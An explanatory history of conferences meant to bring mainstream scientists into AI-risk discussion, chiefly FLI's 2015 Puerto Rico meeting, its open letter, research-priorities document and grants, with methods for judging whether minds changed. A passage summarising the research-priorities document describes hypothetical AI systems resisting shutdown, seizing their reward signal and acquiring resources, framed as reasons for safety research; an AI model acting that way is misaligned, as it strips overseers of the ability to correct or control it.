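# Conferences Meant to Bring Mainstream Scientists into the Discussion of AI Risk

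## Why meetings were used, and how to tell whether they changed minds

Since 2015, several organisations have held invitation-only conferences where established scientists spend a few days with people who study large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, organised one in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and another in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, began in 2023, and an assembly of Nobel laureates met in Rome in July 2026. The organisers hoped to reach mainstream scientists, meaning established researchers in AI or another field who did not already work on these dangers.

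Catastrophic AI risk usually refers to the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Participants in the 2024 IDAIS meeting warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" of advanced systems could be catastrophic for everyone, in a statement reprinted in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Existential risk is the extreme case, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and people who worry about control largely worry that this work will fail. They worry more about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines above some threshold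 would improve themselves, use the improvement to find further improvements, and so leave human ability far behind, which he called an "intelligence explosion", according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

Good's idea had circulated in print for half a century before the Puerto Rico conference, and novels and films had made a version of it widely familiar. Neither had done much to make AI researchers take it seriously. The Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave a reason in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the conference. He said the warnings came from outside the field, and researchers found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Another paper from the same outsiders would have been received the same way.

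Meetings also let researchers learn what their colleagues thought of AI safety work, which they could not learn from papers. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an attendee's account, says one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo". The talk included the story of a postdoc who hid his study of AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Neither could have discovered this by reading papers on the subject. When eminent people praise the research at a meeting and others applaud, everyone there sees the applause and sees that everyone else has seen it. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and it makes the topic safer to discuss back at work.

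Privacy also helped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers kept the press out and applied the Chatham House Rule "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". The rule normally lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, but FLI's stricter version barred them from sharing a speaker's words at all without permission. The 2017 programme also gave sceptics an excuse to attend. In Slate Star Codex's half-joking account, the afternoon on superintelligence was placed between sessions on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and job losses, so guests could claim they had come to discuss job losses.

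The postdoc and his professor had not changed their minds, though. A meeting can make people more willing to say what they already think, and it can also make agreement look wider than it is. A Slate Star Codex post said the 2017 conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

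### Three earlier meetings

Organisers of AI meetings chose Asilomar in 2009 and again in 2017. The site was already known for a 1975 meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and some of them feared that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a gene for a toxin or for cancer. In July 1974 a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how the work might resume. Berg drew up the final invitation list. Sixteen journalists accepted places on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. On the last morning Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement, and four or five people opposed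 it. The next day a committee of the US National Institutes of Health adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

Fredrickson's narrative gives reasons to doubt that the vote shows 150 people were persuaded of a hazard. The evening before, a panel of lawyers had talked about liability suits and the chance that the secretary of labor would end up writing the rules, and the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". Positions also moved in both directions during the week. All but one member of the working group on animal viruses first held that existing guidelines were mostly adequate. A day later the whole group endorsed stronger containment, closer to what the lone dissenter had wanted. James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium, called for its end on the second day. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, responded by asking what had changed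 in six months. Watson voted against the final statement.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, credited Asilomar's success to the scientists doing the experiments, who raised the alarm themselves before any opposition had become entrenched. He doubted that the model would work where economic self-interest or deep ethical conflict was already present. Selman pointed out in 2015 that AI differed in another way, because biologists could contain or ban particular experiments, while AI researchers, even those who had come to think that human-level AI was approaching, had no agreed remedy.

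The Pugwash Conferences are the model for meetings across a political divide. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for scientists to assess the danger of nuclear weapons, and two years later, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, twenty-two of them met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They came as individuals and talked in private, with a candour that *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* says official negotiations "seldom attained". The physicist Leo Szilard attended, and in *Leo Szilard*, an account he drafted that August, he dwelt on informal talk in which a man could answer "with a frown or a smile without having to say anything". Diplomats now call it Track II dialogue when people who do not represent their governments discuss a matter between states.

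Pugwash's best-known claim of influence concerns missile defence. According to Pugwash (2025), citing Matthew Evangelista's history *Unarmed Forces* (1999), American scientists used meetings between 1961 and 1975 to convince Soviet colleagues that such defences would be counterproductive, and the Soviet scientists convinced their leaders. The two states limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. It is easier to believe that the Americans convinced Soviet scientists than that those scientists convinced their leaders, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to want an arms agreement and left few records of the advice they took. In the United States, by Pugwash's own account, Congress started listening to the scientific critics only after suburban residents objected to nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, which had little to do with private dialogue. The participants had also come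 to Pugwash already worried about nuclear war. The meetings may have changed their opinion of one weapon system, which is a smaller change than convincing people that a danger they had not worried about is serious.

Before FLI existed, AI researchers had held their own meeting on long-term risk, and its conclusions were reassuring. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the field's scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he and Selman chaired. The panel had twenty-five members in three subgroups. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists them, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. They conferred for months by email and telephone before meeting at Asilomar in February 2009. Several presented highlights at the field's international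 joint conference that July, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009).

The interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, is the best available baseline for mainstream AI opinion before 2015. It described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup on these questions wanted scientists to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to turn attention back to shorter-term problems. The chairs noted that AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing, whereas a rush of discoveries had alarmed biologists in 1975.

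The panel's report is an imperfect baseline for opinion in 2009. The panel did agree that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was. Horvitz and Selman, the chairs, summarised the general mood without counting opinions, so their report doesn't show what Ng or Grosz, for example, thought at the time. They also wrote partly to calm a public that they believed was overexcited by films and popular books, and may therefore have understated any disagreement.

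### What would count as a change of view

Showing that a meeting changed a scientist's opinion requires a record of that opinion from before and after the meeting, and some idea of how the opinions of similar scientists who did not attend changed over the same period. The first record should ideally predate the invitation, because people tend to remember their old opinions in a way that fits how they now describe themselves. The second should come some months after the meeting, when the effect of the pleasant company has worn off. Both should answer the same question, because a researcher who called extinction from AI absurd in 2014 and AI safety important in 2016 may have held both opinions all along.

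The comparison with colleagues who did not attend is most often missing, and it matters because of selection effects. Organisers choose whom to invite, and the people who accept differ from those who decline. Suppose an organiser invites 200 computer scientists and 60 come. By the end, 45 of the 60 call catastrophic risk a serious problem, compared with a quarter of the profession at large. If 42 of them already thought so before the meeting, the net gain is three people. Slate Star Codex nearly overlooked selection effects in 2017. Most of the economists at Asilomar seemed convinced that automation was already causing unemployment, but a friend pointed out that economists who go to AI conferences might be unusual. The blogger then looked up a standing panel of economists who had not been selected for an interest in AI, and found that they were uncertain but leaned the same way.

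Signatures are hard to interpret for a different reason. Organisers who want many names have an incentive to write a text that sceptics can sign. A professor who expects machines to escape human control within twenty years could sign a statement that reads, in full, "AI research should aim at systems that are safe and that benefit everyone." So could a colleague who considers that a fantasy and has hospital software in mind. The same doubt applies to the open letter of January 2015 and the 23 principles of January 2017. Slate Star Codex, who took part in the debate over the principles, called most of them "generic platitudes".

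Signing a letter is weak evidence of agreeing with it, even when the letter makes a strong demand. In March 2023 FLI published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec, wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and that no large majority shared the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter. They shared a feeling that development was going too fast, and they wanted companies, regulators or the public to notice. The paper began as coursework and was not peer reviewed,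 and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that they heard only from people who had signed and cared to reply. That bias hardly weakens the point about signatures, since a few signatories who reject most of the text are enough to show that people sign letters they disagree with.

AI also kept improving while the meetings took place, which makes it hard to tell whether the meetings changed minds. Selman told the Puerto Rico conference that sentiment had already shifted among "a good fraction of AI researchers" in the roughly five years since the AAAI panel. He attributed the shift to a series of events, mainly that computers were starting to see and hear after fifty years. The shift he described happened before FLI's first conference opened. The same problem applies to IDAIS, which began within a year of ChatGPT's release.

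An invented case shows how a comparison group deals with this. Suppose that 100 researchers attend a meeting in 2022 and that 100 similar researchers do not, and that 30 in each group are worried about catastrophic risk beforehand. By 2024 the figure is 60 among those who went and 55 among those who stayed away. The attenders gained 30 and the others gained 25 without any meeting, so the meeting's own contribution is about five:

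(60 − 30) − (55 − 30) = 5

Without the second group, the organisers could claim credit for all 30. The more closely the groups match, the more reliable the subtraction is. But it will underestimate the meeting's effect if attenders go home and persuade colleagues who stayed away, which is a serious possibility for conferences meant to make a subject respectable.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

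The evidence that a meeting changed minds consists, from weakest to strongest, of organisers' claims, signatures, first-person accounts, changes in what people work on, and opinions measured before and after the meeting.

Organisers' accounts are weak evidence that a meeting changed minds, because organisers have a stake in its success and mostly hear what guests say to a host. Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting, credits Pugwash with a part in treaties on nuclear testing, proliferation and missile defence, as well as conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and he presents the AI dialogues as a similar exchange. He may be right, but his account adds little evidence. A signature is better evidence because it ties a named person to a fixed text, and it is stronger still when the person has something to lose by signing. The biologists who raised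 their hands in 1975, for example, were accepting restrictions on their own experiments.

In a first-person account, people can explain what changed their minds, which a signature doesn't show. Such an account is most convincing when the person had publicly stated the opposite opinion, can point to a particular argument or conversation, and has nothing to gain by saying so. But these accounts can mislead, because guests are polite, people tend to remember events in ways that fit their story, and those who left unconvinced seldom write about it.

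A change of work is harder to fake, since a scientist who moves to a new problem gives up years on an old one. But a researcher can also follow a grant into a field without revising any belief about catastrophe, and Slate Star Codex reported that attendees in 2017 talked about the "lucrative grants" they had won in AI safety. Dates can rule out some cases, because a project that was under way before the invitation went out cannot have resulted from the meeting.

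The best evidence would come from asking attendees and comparable non-attendees the same questions before and after a meeting. Persuasion experiments also assign participants to a discussion at random, which removes the selection effect, but their setting is quite unlike a retreat for eminent scientists. Organisers could not easily fill half the seats at such a retreat by lottery, but they could send a short questionnaire before attendees travel and another six months later at little cost.

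## Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less than a year old when it held the Puerto Rico conference. Its five founders were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, who did research in developmental psychology; Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard doctoral student in statistics; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funded several groups that study existential risk. The founders wanted to improve the quality of life through "technological stewardship", according to SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's 2017 book, *Life 3.0*. The speakers at their launch event at MIT in May 2014 included a geneticist and a Nobel laureate in physics (Future of Life Institute, 2014). FLI was still a volunteer organisation in January 2015, according to the University of Washington's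 *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015).

None of the founders was an established AI researcher, and Selman said researchers dismissed warnings from outside the field. The founders put together an eleven-person scientific organising committee that included only one of them, Tegmark. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who together wrote the standard AI textbook, joined. So did Horvitz and Selman, the chairs of the 2009 AAAI panel, and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. An AI professor who had never heard of FLI would have recognised most of the committee. Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that Tallinn had co-founded, provided money and organisational support.

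### What the organisers wanted

The Future of Life Institute said the conference's goal was to identify "promising research directions" that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The organisers could have met this technical aim with a good list of research topics, even if nobody at the conference became more worried about AI.

Tegmark later told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview about *Life 3.0*, that FLI had wanted to do more than hold a conference and bring about a round of grants. Conn (2015) opened FLI's year-end newsletter, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, with a Washington Post article arguing that the "beneficial AI movement" had gone mainstream, and said FLI was grateful to have helped.

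The two aims are compatible but call for different evidence of success. If the conference was meant to find research topics, its success depends on whether the topics were good, but if it was meant to make the subject respectable, getting eminent people to sign a text was a success in itself, even if they had agreed with all of it before they arrived. FLI's later accounts also come from people who knew how things had turned out, and Tegmark may have given the conference a clearer purpose in 2017 than it had in 2014.

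Both aims help to explain why the Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept journalists out and did not publicise the conference until it was over. Its public introduction to the subject, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, says many AI researchers roll their eyes at articles that pair a warning from Stephen Hawking with a picture of an armed robot. It adds that two people who know each other's opinions only from quotes in the press will probably think they disagree more than they do. With reporters present, a researcher who voiced a tentative worry risked being quoted in an alarmist article, and a sceptic risked a headline about complacency.

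The strict confidentiality rule limits what outsiders can learn about the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) notes that most speakers agreed to post their slides, but they had prepared those slides before hearing anyone else speak. FLI's published record does not include any remarks participants may have made there about whether an argument had changed their minds or whether they had heard anything new.

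### The programme from 2 to 5 January

Guests arrived in San Juan on Friday 2 January for an evening reception. On Saturday morning there was a review talk on each of the four themes. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington spoke on law, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future. After lunch, guests had more than two hours for free time and small-group discussion on the beach. The late-afternoon session was about jobs and growth, with talks by Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford.

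Participants took up the contentious questions on Sunday. In the morning, Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University discussed whether and when human-level AI would arrive. The organisers asked people to hold questions about what would happen after that, including whether machines would have goals, until the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The speakers at that session were Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before; Selman; Tallinn; and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla. A banquet on the beach followed. On Monday morning the psychologist Joshua Greene, the ethicist Heather Roff and the lawyer David Vladeck spoke on law and ethics, and everyone left after lunch.

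Separating Sunday's two sessions was sensible. People who disagree about whether human-level AI is possible tend to return to that argument whenever someone raises its dangers, and the programme gave them a chance to argue about it first. The separation also meant that most of the conference dealt with subjects hardly anyone in AI considered disreputable. There were five formal sessions of three hours each, and only one of them, along with Russell's talk, was chiefly about the long-term danger.

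The speakers in that session did not represent the range of opinion in the field. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk had already said publicly that they were worried. The panellists were Legg, who had worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines for his doctorate; Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who had just finished a book on the technological singularity; Vernor Vinge, who had predicted in a 1993 essay that superhuman AI would end the human era; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). None of the speakers was there to argue that an intelligence explosion was fiction, although sceptics in the audience may well have said so in the discussion. Selman had co-chaired a panel that doubted the idea, but he had come to report that opinion was shifting.

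### Who came

The Future of Life Institute put the attendance at about 80. Its participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), has 77 biographies. The caption to the group photograph has 79 names, seven of them without a biography. Five people with biographies are missing from the photograph, so the two sources list 84 people in total.

FLI did not break the list down by field. The table sorts the 77 people by their main affiliation at the time, and FLI did not do this sorting. The right-hand column shows how many people in each group are also listed among the "prominent signatories" of the open letter that came out of the conference.

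| Group | People | Among the prominent signatories |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers in AI and neighbouring fields | 20 | 16 |
| Companies and investors | 21 | 11 |
| Risk organisations | 20 | 13 |
| Economics | 5 | 1 |
| Law, philosophy and ethics | 5 | 0 |
| Other sciences | 3 | 0 |
| Others | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 77 | 42 |

Of the twenty people from risk organisations, six worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, six belonged to FLI, five to MIRI and three to CSER. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Robin Hanson is listed under economics, though he was also an associate of FHI, and Michael Vassar under companies, though he had once run MIRI under its earlier name. Moving both would raise the figure to 22. Either way, there were about as many people from organisations that existed to study or publicise such dangers as there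 were university AI researchers.

Eleven of the 21 people from companies came from Google or DeepMind. They included Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist working on neural networks, but also Google's general counsel and members of its policy and communications staff.

The university group included some of the most senior figures in the field. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University was president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). These were two of the main professional organisations for AI researchers. Mitchell had founded Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and was a past president of AAAI. Sutton was known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and had co-written its textbook. Tomaso Poggio directed a large centre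 at MIT for research on brains and machines. FLI also listed Christof Koch, a neuroscientist known for his work on consciousness, but he may not have come, since he is in neither the photograph nor the programme.

Fewer mainstream scientists attended than the attendance figure suggests. Twelve of the twenty university researchers were professors, and four were doctoral students. Three of the professors, Russell, Shanahan and Vinge, had already written about where AI might lead. The other nine worked in AI or a neighbouring field and fit the description of a mainstream scientist: Dietterich, Rossi, Mitchell, Sutton, Poggio, Selman, Osborne, Margaret Boden of Sussex and David Parkes of Harvard. A looser definition would add several of the company researchers and the three people from other sciences, but even then the people the conference was meant to win over made up about a fifth of those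 attending.

### What a signatory of the open letter accepted

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January, six days after the conference. The letter is four paragraphs long and moves from claims that nobody in the field would dispute to a recommendation that few would dispute.

In the opening paragraph, signatories endorsed only a short, textbook history of the field. For about twenty years, AI researchers had concentrated on building "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them, and had succeeded at tasks such as recognising speech and classifying images.

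In the next paragraph, the signatories wrote that once a technique becomes commercially valuable, small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more research. They agreed that AI was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. They called the potential benefits huge and said that ending disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". They concluded that researchers should study how to obtain those benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", which is the letter's strongest term for anything that might go wrong.

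In the third paragraph, the signatories recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". To someone at MIRI, that clause stated the alignment problem, on which humanity's survival might depend, but an engineer who built driverless cars could read it as ordinary quality control. The paragraph cites the AAAI panel as a forerunner but leaves out the panel's scepticism. It also refers readers to a longer document for "many examples" of useful research. Signatories therefore accepted that such examples existed, but did not have to agree with everything in the document.

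The last paragraph is a single sentence in which the signatories call this research "important and timely" and say that some of it could begin at once. "Timely" is the closest the letter comes to a controversial claim, because someone who thought advanced AI was centuries away might want to delay the research. But the recommendation also covers near-term problems, so that person could still sign it in good conscience.

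The letter does not mention extinction, catastrophe, superintelligence or human-level AI, nor does it use the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". The signatories set no deadline for the work, proposed no sum of money and did not ask anyone to slow down. A reader at the University of Georgia's AI institute, writing in the university's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), called the letter "rather modest" and thought most of the research topics reasonable.

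### The research-priorities document

The longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), contains more that a sceptic might object to. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at FHI, wrote the first version. They thanked seventeen people by name for comments, including Dietterich, Rossi, Selman, Parkes and Osborne. Commenting on a draft takes more effort than signing a letter, so there is slightly better evidence that those five engaged with the subject, though someone can comment on a draft in order to tone it down. The surviving version dates from 23 January, almost two weeks after the letter's release, so the earliest signatories had endorsed an earlier text.

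More than half of the main text concerns the short term. This part begins with economics, including which jobs machines will take over first and what policies might help the people who lose them. Law and ethics come next, including who is liable when a driverless car crashes and whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. The computer science falls under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity concerns whether the specification was the right one. Security covers deliberate attacks, and control covers whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

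Verification and validity are easy to confuse, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what anyone wanted. The paper uses an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If a robot vacuum cleaner can empty its own container and its goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again for ever. It meets its requirement, but the requirement should have been a clean floor.

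The long-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" reuses the same four headings for systems that could "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". Under validity, it points out that nobody knows how to write down human preferences in full, and that a very capable system trained on rewards might seize control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. Under security, it proposes research on "containers" for systems that might misbehave. The section on control has the argument that worried MIRI and FHI most. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't complete the task once it is off. For similar reasons, it would gain from acquiring information and other resources, whatever the task. The paper calls for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown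 or alteration.

This is the reasoning behind most fears of losing control of AI, but the paper puts it very mildly. It says that a system which resists being switched off "could become problematic" and that its pursuit of resources "could lead to undesired consequences". It never mentions extinction. The idea that superintelligent machines might "threaten humanity" appears once, in a quotation from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study of AI, which Horvitz had set out in 2014. In the Stanford text, that idea is followed immediately by the question of whether such outcomes are possible at all.

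The document also quotes the AAAI panel's report. The quotation includes the panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion and its support for more research, but an ellipsis replaces its doubts about a large-scale loss of control. The quotation appeared in a section on loss of control, so anyone who knew the panel only from this document would have thought the panel less sceptical than it was.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified long-term research by analogy with insurance. According to the paper, few people would claim with great confidence that the chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future was negligible. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had wrongly dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Even a small chance could justify the research, just as homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen.

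Some simple arithmetic shows why people with very different beliefs could accept this argument. Let p be the probability of a disaster, r the fraction of that probability which research would remove, L the loss if the disaster happens and c the cost of the research. The research is worth paying for if

p × r × L > c

Suppose the loss would be $100 trillion and a $50 million programme would remove one-thousandth of the probability. Someone who puts the probability at 50 percent would expect the programme to save $50 billion, and someone who puts it at 1 percent would still expect it to save $1 billion, far more than it costs. Under these invented figures, everyone who thinks the chance is above one in 2,000 should favour the research. The argument works well for recruiting signatories because it applies to people with very different estimates, so readers can infer almost nothing from a signature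 about how worried the signatory was.

The comparison with insurance also depends on the unstated assumption that people can find out something useful before the dangerous systems exist. Research helps only if they can, whereas an insurance policy pays out whether or not the homeowner understands fire. If they can't, r is close to zero and the size of p makes little difference.

### Had "essentially everyone" signed?

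Conn summed up the conference's effect by writing that beforehand "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety", and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". This doesn't establish a large change of opinion, because it compares AI researchers in general with the conference's guests, about a quarter of whom came from risk organisations.

Many of the guests had been thinking about the subject for years. Selman and Mitchell had both served on the 2009 panel. Rossi was already co-chairing an AAAI committee on the impact and ethics of AI, and Boden had helped write a set of principles for robotics that a British research council published in 2011. In 2014 Russell had published an article with Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek in which they compared AI to a superior alien civilisation that had announced it was coming, and complained that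 people were doing almost nothing to prepare.

The audience seems to have been sympathetic from the start. Russell spoke on the first morning, before any discussions that might have changed people's minds. When he mentioned the belief that only Luddites who know little about AI worry about it, the audience "laughed loudly", according to the Future of Life Institute. This is weak evidence, since the twenty people from risk organisations could have produced much of the laughter, but a sceptical audience would have been less likely to find the remark so funny.

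It is hard to check whether nearly everyone signed the letter, but at least 44 of the 77 people with biographies in the participant list (57 percent) did. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes 42 of them. It omits Tegmark, the letter's contact person, and Calo. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) records that Tegmark signed, and the University of Washington reported that Calo did. An entry on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which lists one attendee's activities, confirms that the letter was "circulated at the conference" and that the attendee signed it. CSER counted more than 70 signatories on the day of release, but they included Hawking, Norvig and Horvitz, none of whom has a biography in the participant list or appears in the photograph.

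Conn's claim may still be true. The people missing from the list are mostly lawyers, economists, company staff and FLI's own members, whom FLI had little reason to advertise. Seven of the nine mainstream professors are on the list. Sutton and Poggio are not, but Tegmark is missing too, so their absence does not show that they refused.

People who signed without attending pose more difficulty for FLI's account. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in neural networks, are on the list of prominent signatories, but none is on the participant list or in the photograph. Oren Etzioni, another member of the 2009 panel, also signed without attending. Anyone could add a name online, and when *AI Magazine* printed the letter later in 2015, its editor put the total at nearly 7,000. If thousands of people signed without going to Puerto Rico, an attendee's signature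 does not show that the conference persuaded that person. FLI could fairly reply that the organisers produced the letter and the first impressive set of names, and that later signatories followed. The conference would then be important for getting researchers to state publicly a view that many of them could have held already.

FLI also asked the AI researchers at the conference when human-level AI would become at least as likely as not. The median answer was 2045. Most gave a date before 2060, but some said it would take hundreds of years or more. FLI did not report how many researchers answered or whether any were from MIRI or FHI. No earlier poll of the same people exists, so the results cannot show that anyone's estimate changed. The question was also only about timing, so a researcher who answered 2045 could still expect human-level AI to be harmless. The poll does show that the three-day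 conference had not produced agreement on timing by the time FLI asked, although some guests whose estimates were centuries apart had probably signed the same letter.

### Andrew Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, the most prominent AI researcher to object in public that year, does not appear among the conference's participants. He had been a member of the 2009 panel, taught machine learning at Stanford, and helped to create Google's deep learning project, Google Brain, before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. At a conference in San Francisco early in 2015, Ng argued that the worst case for AI was widespread unemployment, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). In an interview that appeared by late February, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he and his colleagues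 were building to AI wiping out humanity. He also compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He still held this view in the autumn, when Fortune published an interview with him, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015).

Ng's remark about Mars, often quoted as a joke, makes an argument about whether safety research done now would turn out to be relevant. People who tried to solve overcrowding on Mars now would waste their time, because they know nothing about the settlements that might one day have the problem. Likewise, if nobody knew how existing software would lead to dangerous software, they couldn't tell which safety research would matter. This view is compatible with everything the signatories said about pitfalls. Unemployment, which Ng considered the real danger, was the first topic in the research-priorities document.

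The Future of Life Institute replied that the Mars remark misleads people who know nothing else about Ng. It said that he did care about AI safety and put short-term problems first simply because he expected human-level AI later than others did. It also argued that some safety problems may take decades to solve, so researchers should start well before they know when they will need the answers. This is a good reply to the claim that the problem is too distant, but a weaker one to the claim that it is too obscure. The structure of the research-priorities document is a better answer to the second claim, because each long-term topic grows out of a short-term one. Better methods for verifying software or learning what people want would be useful in cars and hospitals even if human-level AI never arrived. That answer is weaker for topics such as containers for superintelligent systems, which have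 little use in the meantime.

In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) argued more broadly that the two sides hardly disagreed. She quoted Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex and had collected statements by prominent AI researchers. In his summary, both sceptics and believers thought that a few bright people should start on the early parts of the problem, and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, but they put the two points in opposite order. Krakovna found this encouraging, and concluded that AI researchers agreed that hype was bad and that research into the risks was good.

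Alexander's survey cannot show how common either view was, because he included researchers on his main list only if they had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a coming singularity. His joke fairly describes what people on both sides said they wanted in 2015, but they agreed partly because the request was so small. Ng could have supported a few people working on early questions and still thought it a mistake to spend millions of dollars on those questions, or to encourage a generation of doctoral students to build careers on them.

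## The research grants that followed Puerto Rico

On 15 January 2015, ten days after the conference ended, Elon Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) carried the press release, in which he said: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and would therefore pay for the work. The open letter he had in mind never used the word "safety", so he read more into the signatures than the text contained. Before he went to Puerto Rico, he had said publicly that he was worried about AI, and he was already an adviser to CSER, which welcomed the gift. He therefore didn't need persuading, though the conference may have settled when he gave and to whom.

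### From the donation to 37 awards

FLI soon invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million, and published the research-priorities document alongside the call. Small teams and individuals could apply for project grants, and larger groups could apply to found a centre for policy and forecasting. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), universities could take no more than 15 percent for overheads, and Musk's money had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years.

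Nearly 300 applicants responded. AI experts reviewed the first-round proposals, and FLI then advised the finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance. A review panel met in late June to choose the winners. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are* that 37 teams, about one in eight applicants, would share about $7 million, but FLI's archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

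The total exceeded Musk's $6 million because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was then a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. GiveWell also worried that rejection would demoralise talented applicants and make them lose interest in the subject.

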